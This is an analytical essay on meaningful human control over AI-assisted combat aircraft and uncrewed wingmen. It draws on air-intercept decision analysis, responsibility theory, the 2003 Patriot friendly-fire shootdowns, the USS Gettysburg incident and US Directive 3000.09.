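# Meaningful human control and human-machine teaming in combat aircraft that use AI

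## What a pilot decides in an air engagement, and when that decision counts as control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans, not machines, decide on the use of force, with enough understanding, time and ability to intervene for the decision to be theirs. The phrase dates from 2013 and is used in the international debate about autonomous weapons, much of which concerns attacks on people on the ground. In air combat, the targets are mostly other aircraft, which may be tens of kilometres away when the shooting starts, and the fight can be over in two or three minutes.

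Air forces are giving AI three jobs in air combat: flying crewed fighters, recommending shots to their pilots, and operating uncrewed wingmen, which are aircraft that carry missiles beside a crewed fighter and take tasks from a human. These are forms of human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems divide a task between them and adjust the division as conditions change. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten overlapping terms in this area and distinguishes teaming by a shared objective, pursued through interaction and communication. According to the survey, a good team also needs a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the goals and of who does what.

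Air forces also promise that a human will decide when to use weapons. Machines already do much of the work in an ordinary fighter without AI, so looking at one first helps show what that promise covers.

### The engagement, step by step

*An Information Processing Classification of Beyond-Visual-Range Air Intercepts* (Houck, Whitaker and Kendall, 1993), written for the US Air Force, is one of the more detailed public descriptions of what a pilot decides in an air engagement. It analyzes a single mission in which two F-15Cs defend a ground target against two MiG-27 bombers and four escorting fighters. Most of the fight takes place beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. One co-author was a retired fighter pilot, and six F-15C instructors checked the analysis. Radars, displays and missiles have improved a lot since 1993, so the details are dated, but the order of the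 decisions still makes sense.

**Detect.** The raid begins 60 to 80 nautical miles (roughly 110 to 150 km) out. The F-15s fly a racetrack pattern so that one of them always points its radar at the threat. A controller, on the ground or in a radar aircraft, tells them where to look.

**Track.** The pilots follow each contact and work out which is which, a job they call sorting. The flight leader may have a target off the nose at 20,000 feet while the wingman reports one at the same altitude on a slightly different bearing, and someone has to decide whether that is one aircraft or two. The controller's picture refreshes every 10 to 15 seconds and the fighter's every two or three, so the two pictures never quite match.

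To identify a contact, a pilot draws on electronic identification equipment, information from the controller, and the contact's height and speed. A low, slow contact suggests a bomber, but a pilot may conclude "bomber" from one speed reading and "fighter" from a faster one a few seconds later.

The pilot checks the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against what a pilot may fire. These orders usually set how certain the identification has to be.

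**Choose target and weapon.** The leader picks a formation to attack using the priorities in the mission plan, which are to attack bombers first and as far from the defended point as possible. The pilots then divide the aircraft in that formation between them so that they don't both shoot at the same one. Each F-15C in the scenario has four radar-guided AIM-7M missiles, four heat-seeking AIM-9Ms and a gun.

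**Fire.** The pilot flies to a position from which the missile can reach the target, locks the radar on and launches.

To guide an AIM-7M, the pilot must keep the fighter's radar locked on the target until the missile arrives, because the missile homes on the reflected beam. Meanwhile, the pilot must also watch for incoming missiles. Many newer missiles carry their own radar, so the pilot can stop guiding them sooner.

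**Assess.** Did the missile hit, did the target's turn defeat it, does it need a second shot?

When the aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart, they approach the merge, where they meet within visual range. Each pilot decides whether to continue the attack at close range, defend, turn away to set up another long-range shot, or go home.

In an ordinary crewed fighter the work divides roughly as follows.

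| Step | What the aircraft or missile does automatically | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scans the sky and displays contacts | Chooses the radar mode and where to point it |
| Track | Follows contacts, calculates speed and heading | Matches them with what the wingman and controller report |
| Identify | Queries the contact, analyses its signals | Weighs evidence that may conflict, and decides |
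| Check the rules | Nothing | Everything |
| Choose target and weapon | Calculates whether a missile can reach | Picks the target and the missile |
| Fire | Runs the launch sequence | Gives the command |
| Guide | Steers the missile | Holds the radar lock, if the missile needs it |
| Assess | Shows whether the contact is still there | Judges the result |
| Break off | Warns of hostile radar locks | Decides whether to leave |

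Detection, tracking and guidance are already largely automatic, and most of the pilot's decisions come between identifying a target and firing. Diplomats and lawyers call this part, the selection and engagement of targets, the critical functions. Even here, the pilot decides less when time is short. At close range, Houck and colleagues expected pilots to switch to automatic radar modes, give up sorting, and release weapons immediately after detection and identification.

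### How much time there is

At high altitude, sound travels at about 295 m/s, so two aircraft flying straight at each other at Mach 0.9 each move at about 265 m/s and close at about 530 m/s. At that rate, they cover the 80 km between them in about 150 seconds, and the last 10 km in about 19 seconds. In the 1993 scenario, the closing speed is higher, at 20 nautical miles a minute, or about 620 m/s, and the aircraft close the same 80 km in 130 seconds.

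Turning changes the closing speed, which is v₁ cos θ₁ + v₂ cos θ₂, where each v is an aircraft's speed and each θ is the angle between its course and the line joining the two aircraft. Head-on, both angles are zero and the speeds add. If one aircraft turns to fly at right angles to the line, it contributes nothing to the closing speed. The gap then closes at 265 m/s, and 80 km at that rate would take five minutes. If it instead flies directly away at the same speed as the other aircraft, the gap stops closing. Pilots make these turns on purpose, so the 150 seconds is a worst-case reference more than a forecast.

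Missile flight time has the opposite effect. Suppose a missile averages 1,000 m/s (a round number for illustration) and the pilot fires at 40 km. If the target keeps approaching, the missile reaches it in about 32 seconds. The two fighters close by another 17 km in that time and are about 23 km apart when the missile arrives. The 150 seconds therefore split into 75 for everything before the pilot fires, 32 for the missile's flight and about 44 from its arrival until the aircraft would meet. If the target turns sideways at the moment of launch, the flight takes about 41 seconds, and the missile may run out of energy and miss.

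Those 75 seconds overstate the time the pilot has to decide, because the decision to shoot can't properly begin until the pilot knows what the contact is. If electronic identification establishes that at 50 km and the shot is due at 40 km, the pilot again has only 19 seconds to decide, even at long range and with nothing having gone wrong.

The US Navy training text *Air Combat Maneuvering* warns students of a "very likely requirement" to identify an enemy by eye before shooting, and gives this as one reason why a fight that began at long range ends up at close quarters. If the pilot can make out the type at 10 km, which is optimistic for a small fighter, waiting to do so has taken 130 of the 150 seconds and brought the pilot within range of the other side's missiles. Houck and colleagues similarly write that near the merge a pilot may have 30 seconds for tasks that earlier took three minutes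 or more. They still wanted positive identification before launch, unless the pilot was absolutely certain where the wingman was.

A human decision to fire doesn't guarantee the right target, as a recent case of failed identification suggests. Just after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a press release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, citing three unnamed people familiar with the initial reports. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18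 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* carried a similar version, in which a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to drones, and noted that CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed the details. If the press accounts are right, a human in the cockpit took each of those shots.

### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, compared two British government statements in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked what "control" was supposed to mean. A defence minister told the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" in a 2011 doctrine note to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry held that this would be entirely legal if the system could be shown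 to have assessed the legal principles properly.

The organisation's argument is simple and still the best reason for the extra adjective. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, even for a fully autonomous one. If that counts as human control then every weapon has it and the minister promised nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and named three minimum requirements:

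- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there.
- Action: a human starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each call for fresh thought about target, context and effects. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), says more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

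UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from "meaningful human control", so the phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. In air combat, a pilot who can order an uncrewed wingman home controls the system, and one who tells it which formation to attack has some control over target selection. Only a pilot who judges, at the time, whether to fire a particular missile at a particular aircraft controls the individual attack. An air force could therefore meet either of the weaker standards without giving pilots control over individual attacks.

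The British doctrine note described some autonomy as "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter. A formation of bombers at altitude fits that description better than a street does, but airspace can be cluttered too. In March 2026, Iranian aircraft, drones, ballistic missiles and American fighters were all in the air over Kuwait at once. Article 36 replied to the note that weapons of this kind already existed, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. The case for their lawful use rested on an operator who understood the sensor and controlled where and for how long it ran. The ministry had offered no guidance on how to set those limits.

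Crewed aircraft can also fail Article 36's list, though its supporters say little about this. If the information requirement is read strictly, many F-15C pilots could not have met it in the last 30 seconds before a merge.

### Tracking and tracing

The list covers what an operator should have, but not why those things add up to control. The main philosophical attempt to explain why is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology.

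The Delft account starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A phobia of going outside fails the first test because no reason, however good, gets the person to leave the house. Brainwashing fails the second because the behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. The account then widens "mechanism" to include equipment, so that the pilot, radar, display, software and missile form one decision-making system, and both tests apply to that whole system.

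*Tracking* is the first condition. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts in the world on which those reasons depend. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it works by asking what would have happened otherwise. For a missile shot at an aircraft classed as hostile, it comes to something like this:

1. If the aircraft had not been hostile, the system would not have classed it as hostile.
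2. If it had been hostile under somewhat different conditions (another height, some jamming), the system would still have classed it correctly.
3. If the human reasons had been different, say because a ceasefire had begun, the system would have held its fire.

A system can give correct answers and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Their military example is Goalkeeper, a British naval defence system that they say classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly in the Falklands war because allies used that type. That account is doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper only after the war, but the same problem applies to aircraft. Several countries fly the same types, so recognising an aircraft as an F-15 does not establish which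 country it belongs to.

The test concerns how the system is disposed to behave, and the paper accepts that somebody must set a reasonable threshold of reliability. A single shot, right or wrong, therefore doesn't prove whether tracking held.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. This person needn't be the one at the controls. In one example, pilots defer by default to an airliner's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who finds the equipment useless at that moment may still be responsible if the pilot could have checked it before the flight and didn't. If the pilot did check it but could not have found the fault that way, responsibility lies with the engineers or inspectors.

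The condition is not met when no single person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a shot-recommending system know exactly how it fails under jamming but assume that pilots will handle the moral side. The pilots accept that they are responsible for the shot but believe the software is better than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise without anyone having bad intentions.

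Both conditions can be applied to a single AIM-7M fired at 40 km. Until launch, tracking depends on the identification and on whether the pilot can still act on a doubt. For the next half-minute the pilot still has a crude way to respond. If the wingman calls out that the target is friendly, the pilot can break the radar lock, and the missile loses its guidance. Once a missile has switched to its own radar, this may not be possible, and the pilot then can't act on new information. That isn't automatically a loss of control, since artillery shells can't be called back either, but it means the identification must be that much better at the moment of launch. Tracing requires that someone knew how often the identification equipment errs and how the missile behaves if it loses its target with another aircraft nearby. In a well-run squadron the pilot knows a fair amount of this from training, and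 the rest traces back to the people who tested the weapon and wrote the rules.

A shot can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, as the paper acknowledges, and is plainly guilty. The paper also leaves open whose reasons a system must respond to and how responsive it must be, so two people can accept the whole account and still disagree about whether a particular missile was under meaningful human control.

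### Approving, vetoing and setting limits in advance

Discussions of control often distinguish three arrangements, usually by where the human is relative to a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for an order from a person with weapon release authority, the power to order that particular shot. With a human *on the loop*, also called supervised operation, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, people set limits beforehand (types of target, an area, a period of time) and the machine selects and engages targets within them. US policy instead distinguishes systems by whether a human selected the targets.

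Suppose an uncrewed wingman has identified a contact at 50 km and would fire at 40 km. The human has the same 19 seconds to respond whether the shot requires their approval or goes ahead unless they veto it. If they are too overloaded to respond, perhaps because a missile is approaching their own aircraft, a wingman that needs approval loses the opportunity to fire, and the enemy may get the first shot. A wingman subject only to a veto fires anyway, which in effect makes it an autonomous weapon. Such overload is most likely when the fight is at its worst.

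Limits set in advance make the 19 seconds irrelevant, but they rely on older information. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised during it. Prior control leaves time to think, while real-time control draws on current information but may leave no time to consider it. If a planner clears a block of airspace at eight o'clock and a friendly flight diverts into it at nine, the planner's decision did not account for that flight. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late corrections. Fighter crews have long done something similar. The F-15C pilots of 1993 agreed on contingency plans on the ground because they expected to have no time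 to devise any in the air.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum of how clearly a limit set in advance still counts as a human decision. A guided torpedo merely carries out a decision that someone made at launch. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes at a programmed acoustic signature, and less clear still for an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. They admit that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. In air combat, a missile fired at a locked target is comparable to the torpedo, while an uncrewed wingman ordered to clear a sector of hostile aircraft is closer to the vessel.

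Scholars disagree over whether a human can keep control without approving each attack, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report both sides. Peter Asaro holds that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda thinks that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control even if nobody takes part in the engagement stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since distance in time or space doesn't by itself remove control, but they doubt that commanders could meet the tracing condition in practice. Such a commander would have to know, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the staff can switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. It seems right to require this knowledge, because a human who decides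 earlier has to understand more about the machine.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso asks whether the pilot should take every weapons action, given that the shot may be lost in the seconds a human takes to react. He also asks whether the AI should fire if a hard turn has knocked the pilot unconscious. He leaves both questions open, though he finds it easier to imagine a pilot who flies with AI support than a passenger who manages the battle while the AI points the aircraft and then either fires or lets the passenger fire.

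### Authority without control

Under any of these arrangements, a pilot can have the formal power to decide without really making the decisions. Four terms from research on human performance describe how this happens.

*Workload* is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that current tasks take up. Houck and colleagues use a model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens in which attention comes in separate pools, and two tasks interfere when they draw on the same one. When tasks demand more attention than pilots have, pilots shed work. They ignore the sources that usually tell them least, fall back on rules of thumb and take the first plan that looks good enough. This often works in familiar situations, but Houck and colleagues warn that it can be disastrous in unfamiliar ones. A pilot under pressure may even stop watching the radar warning receiver, which takes very little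 attention. If a request to approve a shot arrives at such a moment, the pilot can give it only the attention that is left and may approve it on the basis of a single symbol on a screen.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. In an air fight it covers the pilot's own aircraft, the rest of the flight, other friendly forces and the enemy, and maintaining it can take all of a pilot's attention. Pilots may also not notice when they have lost it. People tend to hold on to the first explanation that the evidence supported, so a pilot who has decided that a contact is a bomber may go on believing it after the readings have changed. A veto is of little use to a pilot who misunderstands the situation, because nothing prompts them to use it. A pilot who has delegated a task to software must also regain situation awareness before stepping in,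 and 19 seconds may not be enough.

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. F-15C pilots rated their radar as their most trusted source, with good reason, but enemy jamming degrades it, so they should rely on it less when it is jammed. A pilot can't use a system's good average over many training flights to judge how far to trust its recommendation against a new kind of jamming. Pilots who trust a system too much approve bad shots. Rechecking everything leaves a pilot without enough time, and a pilot who rejects sound warnings is also failing to respond to the facts.

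*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. It overlaps with excessive trust but doesn't require it. A pilot may distrust a system and still follow it because checking takes extra seconds. Such a pilot is like Article 36's button-presser, and the bias threatens both of the Delft conditions. The pilot no longer contributes any responsiveness of their own, so tracking depends wholly on the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences, which weakens tracing.

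Accident investigators who look for a human decision in such a case will find one, because a pilot had the authority and the log records the button press. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of designs that give a person a moral task without the time or awareness to perform it, and then leave that person as the scapegoat for the design. A Joint Air Power Competence Centre publication considers who could be blamed if an AI-controlled aircraft makes a fatal error. It lists the pilot, even one with no chance to intervene, the programmer, and "most probably" the commander who ordered the mission. Under the tracing condition, the commander can be held responsible only if they understood what the aircraft was likely to do.

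## Supervised control that failed: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. The 2003 version followed fixed rules and had no AI in the modern sense, but it did much of what designers now want from an uncrewed wingman. It found targets, classified them and could fire at them while a human watched.

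### Two ways of running a battery

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence systems, led the Army's study of Patriot crews after the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which is a form of supervised operation, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

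Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few friendly objects fly that high, and a mistaken shot would be a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, helicopters and returning fighters. Hawley's early studies found its rules too "brittle" for that setting because they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

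This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. The steps were too fast and too complex for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on this mode, and tried without success to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army staffed its batteries with less experienced crews and trained them less.

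### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of Tornados was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed what it identified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, heading straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The target was a friendly aircraft, and its pilot and navigator were killed instantly.

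Patriot's computer had compared the track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its own base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make a battery less likely to overlook an unfamiliar missile, but they also cause more false alarms, and in this case the crew had few ways of recognising one.

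| What might have prevented the shot | Why it didn't |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted IFF query (Mode 4) | The Tornado's IFF had a fault |
| A reply to the unencrypted query (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes at the battery |
| A wider picture of the airspace from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
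| The procedure for aircraft without working IFF | The Tornado crew didn't know that theirs had failed |
| A route home that avoided the batteries | The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the batteries were |
| Waiting a little longer | The Army taught crews to engage early |

The IFF fault occurred even though everyone seems to have done the expected checks. Ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit. If so, Mode 1 may have failed too, and loading its codes might not have saved the aircraft. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

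The computer already used the absence of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile. The Patriot crew probably took the same absence as confirmation of the computer's classification, which meant counting one piece of evidence twice. They needed evidence from another source.

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and had spent little time on the particular missiles Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been frightening, because if the system's classification was correct, they were about to die.

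US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The British list is more useful to a designer because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other seven factors explain why this failure led to two deaths.

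It isn't entirely clear whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it. The British summary says they launched the missile, which suggests approval, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In either case, the crew had a minute to decide, based on the same symbol and the lack of a reply from the aircraft.

### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the incident and adds that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

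Commanders had meanwhile left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account of what followed. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit they were defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, killing Lieutenant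 Nathan White.

The summary did not explain how so many people mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. The later explanation is that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* calls such tracks "ghost tracks". If that is what happened, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because both batteries' radars had helped create the false track.

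Hawley also gives a different account of the order to fire. The tactical director at the battalion command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for an engagement. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor then turned on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18 instead.

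The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado misjudged a real object, whereas the crew that shot down the F/A-18 responded to an object on the display that did not exist. The second crew could consult headquarters and another battery, which the first crew largely could not, but the consultation made things worse. The director may not have decided to fire at all. Article 36's requirement that a human start each attack by a positive act was met only in the sense that a human gave an order and an attack followed.

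An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Holding a veto and being able to use it

To use a veto, an operator needs information that doesn't depend on the machine's classification, enough time to consult it, and controls whose effects are clear. The operator also needs to believe that refusing to fire is acceptable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but almost no independent information to consult. The tactical director had other people's reports, but they repeated the fault, and he misunderstood what his own order would do.

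Patriot's operators had some reason to trust the system, given what they had seen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

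Those numbers explain how a system can have an excellent record and still be dangerous to its own side. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, M the number of real missiles and f the chance that a battery fires at a friendly aircraft during one sortie. If the batteries engage every real missile, the share of their engagements directed at friends is

fN / (fN + M).

Patriot made two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties, so f, the rate of mistaken engagements per sortie, was about 1 in 20,500. Many sorties never came near a battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than f. Even with f this low, two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. If f had been 1 in 4,500, about half of all engagements would have been mistaken. Patriot's success against real missiles is not evidence about f, so a crew that based its trust on those hits alone would have trusted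 the system far too much when a friendly aircraft flew past.

The Army gave crews little chance to learn this. Its own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and instructors measured success largely by whether crews completed the procedures. Such drills work for situations that someone has foreseen. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

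Even well-trained operators would have to cope with a job that the general in charge of Army air defence training described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who only monitor a system notice its faults later than people who operate it, and they take longer to step in. Hawley eventually came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. US systems of this kind had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials would say the requirement was met if anyone at all was at the control station.

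*Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody fixed the problem or included it in operator training. This is close to the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, since the testers understood the fault but the crews had the authority to fire.

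### Whether more operator control would have helped

The Defense Science Board recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more involvement in and control over the system. It also recommended fixing the identification equipment and improving the links between air defence systems, because a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

*Machine Failing* is sceptical of the first recommendation. It argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classifications, and that the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when the Army and its contractor Raytheon designed the software. They left most user testing until the end, when the basic design was too difficult to change.

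That argument is stronger for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. An expert crew at the first battery might have been more willing to wait, but would still have had no IFF reply and no wider air picture. At the battalion command post, knowing which mode the batteries were in might have been enough to prevent the launch. A display that made the consequence of the order obvious might also have prevented it. US policy on autonomous weapons has since required interfaces that keep operators informed of a system's status.

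After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but the rule was never really tested because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley was writing in 2017.

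The Army also began to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it didn't make the courses much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar incidents occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The USS Gettysburg

A more recent investigation found some of the same faults at sea. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, and the US Navy published its findings a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that for weeks, Link 16, the network the ships and jets used to exchange data, had suffered outages and the IFF system had kept failing. The strike group had done essentially nothing about the IFF problems. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly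 F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. They also relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

Unlike in the Tornado case, the ship's system didn't label the aircraft as hostile. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the Navy's report that the jets appeared as "unknown" and that the crew believed them to be anti-ship cruise missiles. Tighter classification criteria would therefore not have fully solved the problem, because when automatic identification fails, an uncertain crew may misidentify the aircraft themselves. The Navy afterwards spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system.

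### What carries over to an uncrewed wingman

A wingman has the same difficulty telling friend from foe, and it has nobody on board to notice a fault. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended remedies for the Tornado that apply almost unchanged to a wingman. He wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a controlling authority after take-off, and he wanted a cockpit warning for every way the IFF equipment can fail. For a wingman, that warning has to reach the pilot in the other aircraft. The pilot would also need to know which evidence the software has already used, to avoid counting a missing IFF reply twice.

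A problem like the ghost track could arise in formations that share sensor data. Three wingmen may all report the same hostile aircraft because each has detected it, or because one has detected it and passed the track to the other two. If a display shows three matching reports without showing where they came from, a pilot is more likely to repeat the mistake that the batteries made in April 2003.

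The self-defence argument applies less well to uncrewed aircraft. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and they could not move the battery out of its way. An uncrewed aircraft can turn away, and if it waits too long, only the aircraft is lost. Its rules can therefore require more certainty before it fires to protect itself. This advantage largely disappears when it is protecting the crewed fighter beside it.

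The pilot's position is mostly worse than the Patriot operator's. An operator may have been bored for hours, but has nothing else to do when the symbol appears. A pilot must also fly the aircraft, and may have only 19 seconds to respond, while the Patriot crew had a minute.

The mix of traffic would change during a single mission. Deep in enemy airspace, an aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query may well be hostile. Near the wingman's own base, such an aircraft is much more likely to be friendly, with a broken transponder, as the Tornado was. A rule that treats silence the same way in both places will be wrong in one of them, so planners would have to set different limits for the flight home.

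## The rules: US Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

Any uncrewed wingman that the US Air Force buys has to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). A revised version took effect on 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Paul Scharre, the analyst who wrote about the warnings in Patriot's operational tests, led the group that drafted the 2012 version and went through the revised text in Scharre (2023).

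The revision clarified the policy more than it tightened it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a list of ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Garamone (2023), writing for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, said the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the result "an inadequate response" to the risks.

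### What the directive requires

The central provision of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The glossary defines 17 terms, including "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

The rest of the provision also requires less than it first appears to. Designers must allow people to exercise judgment but don't have to ensure that they do. Because the provision covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment may come from someone who planned the mission hours earlier and is far from the fighting.

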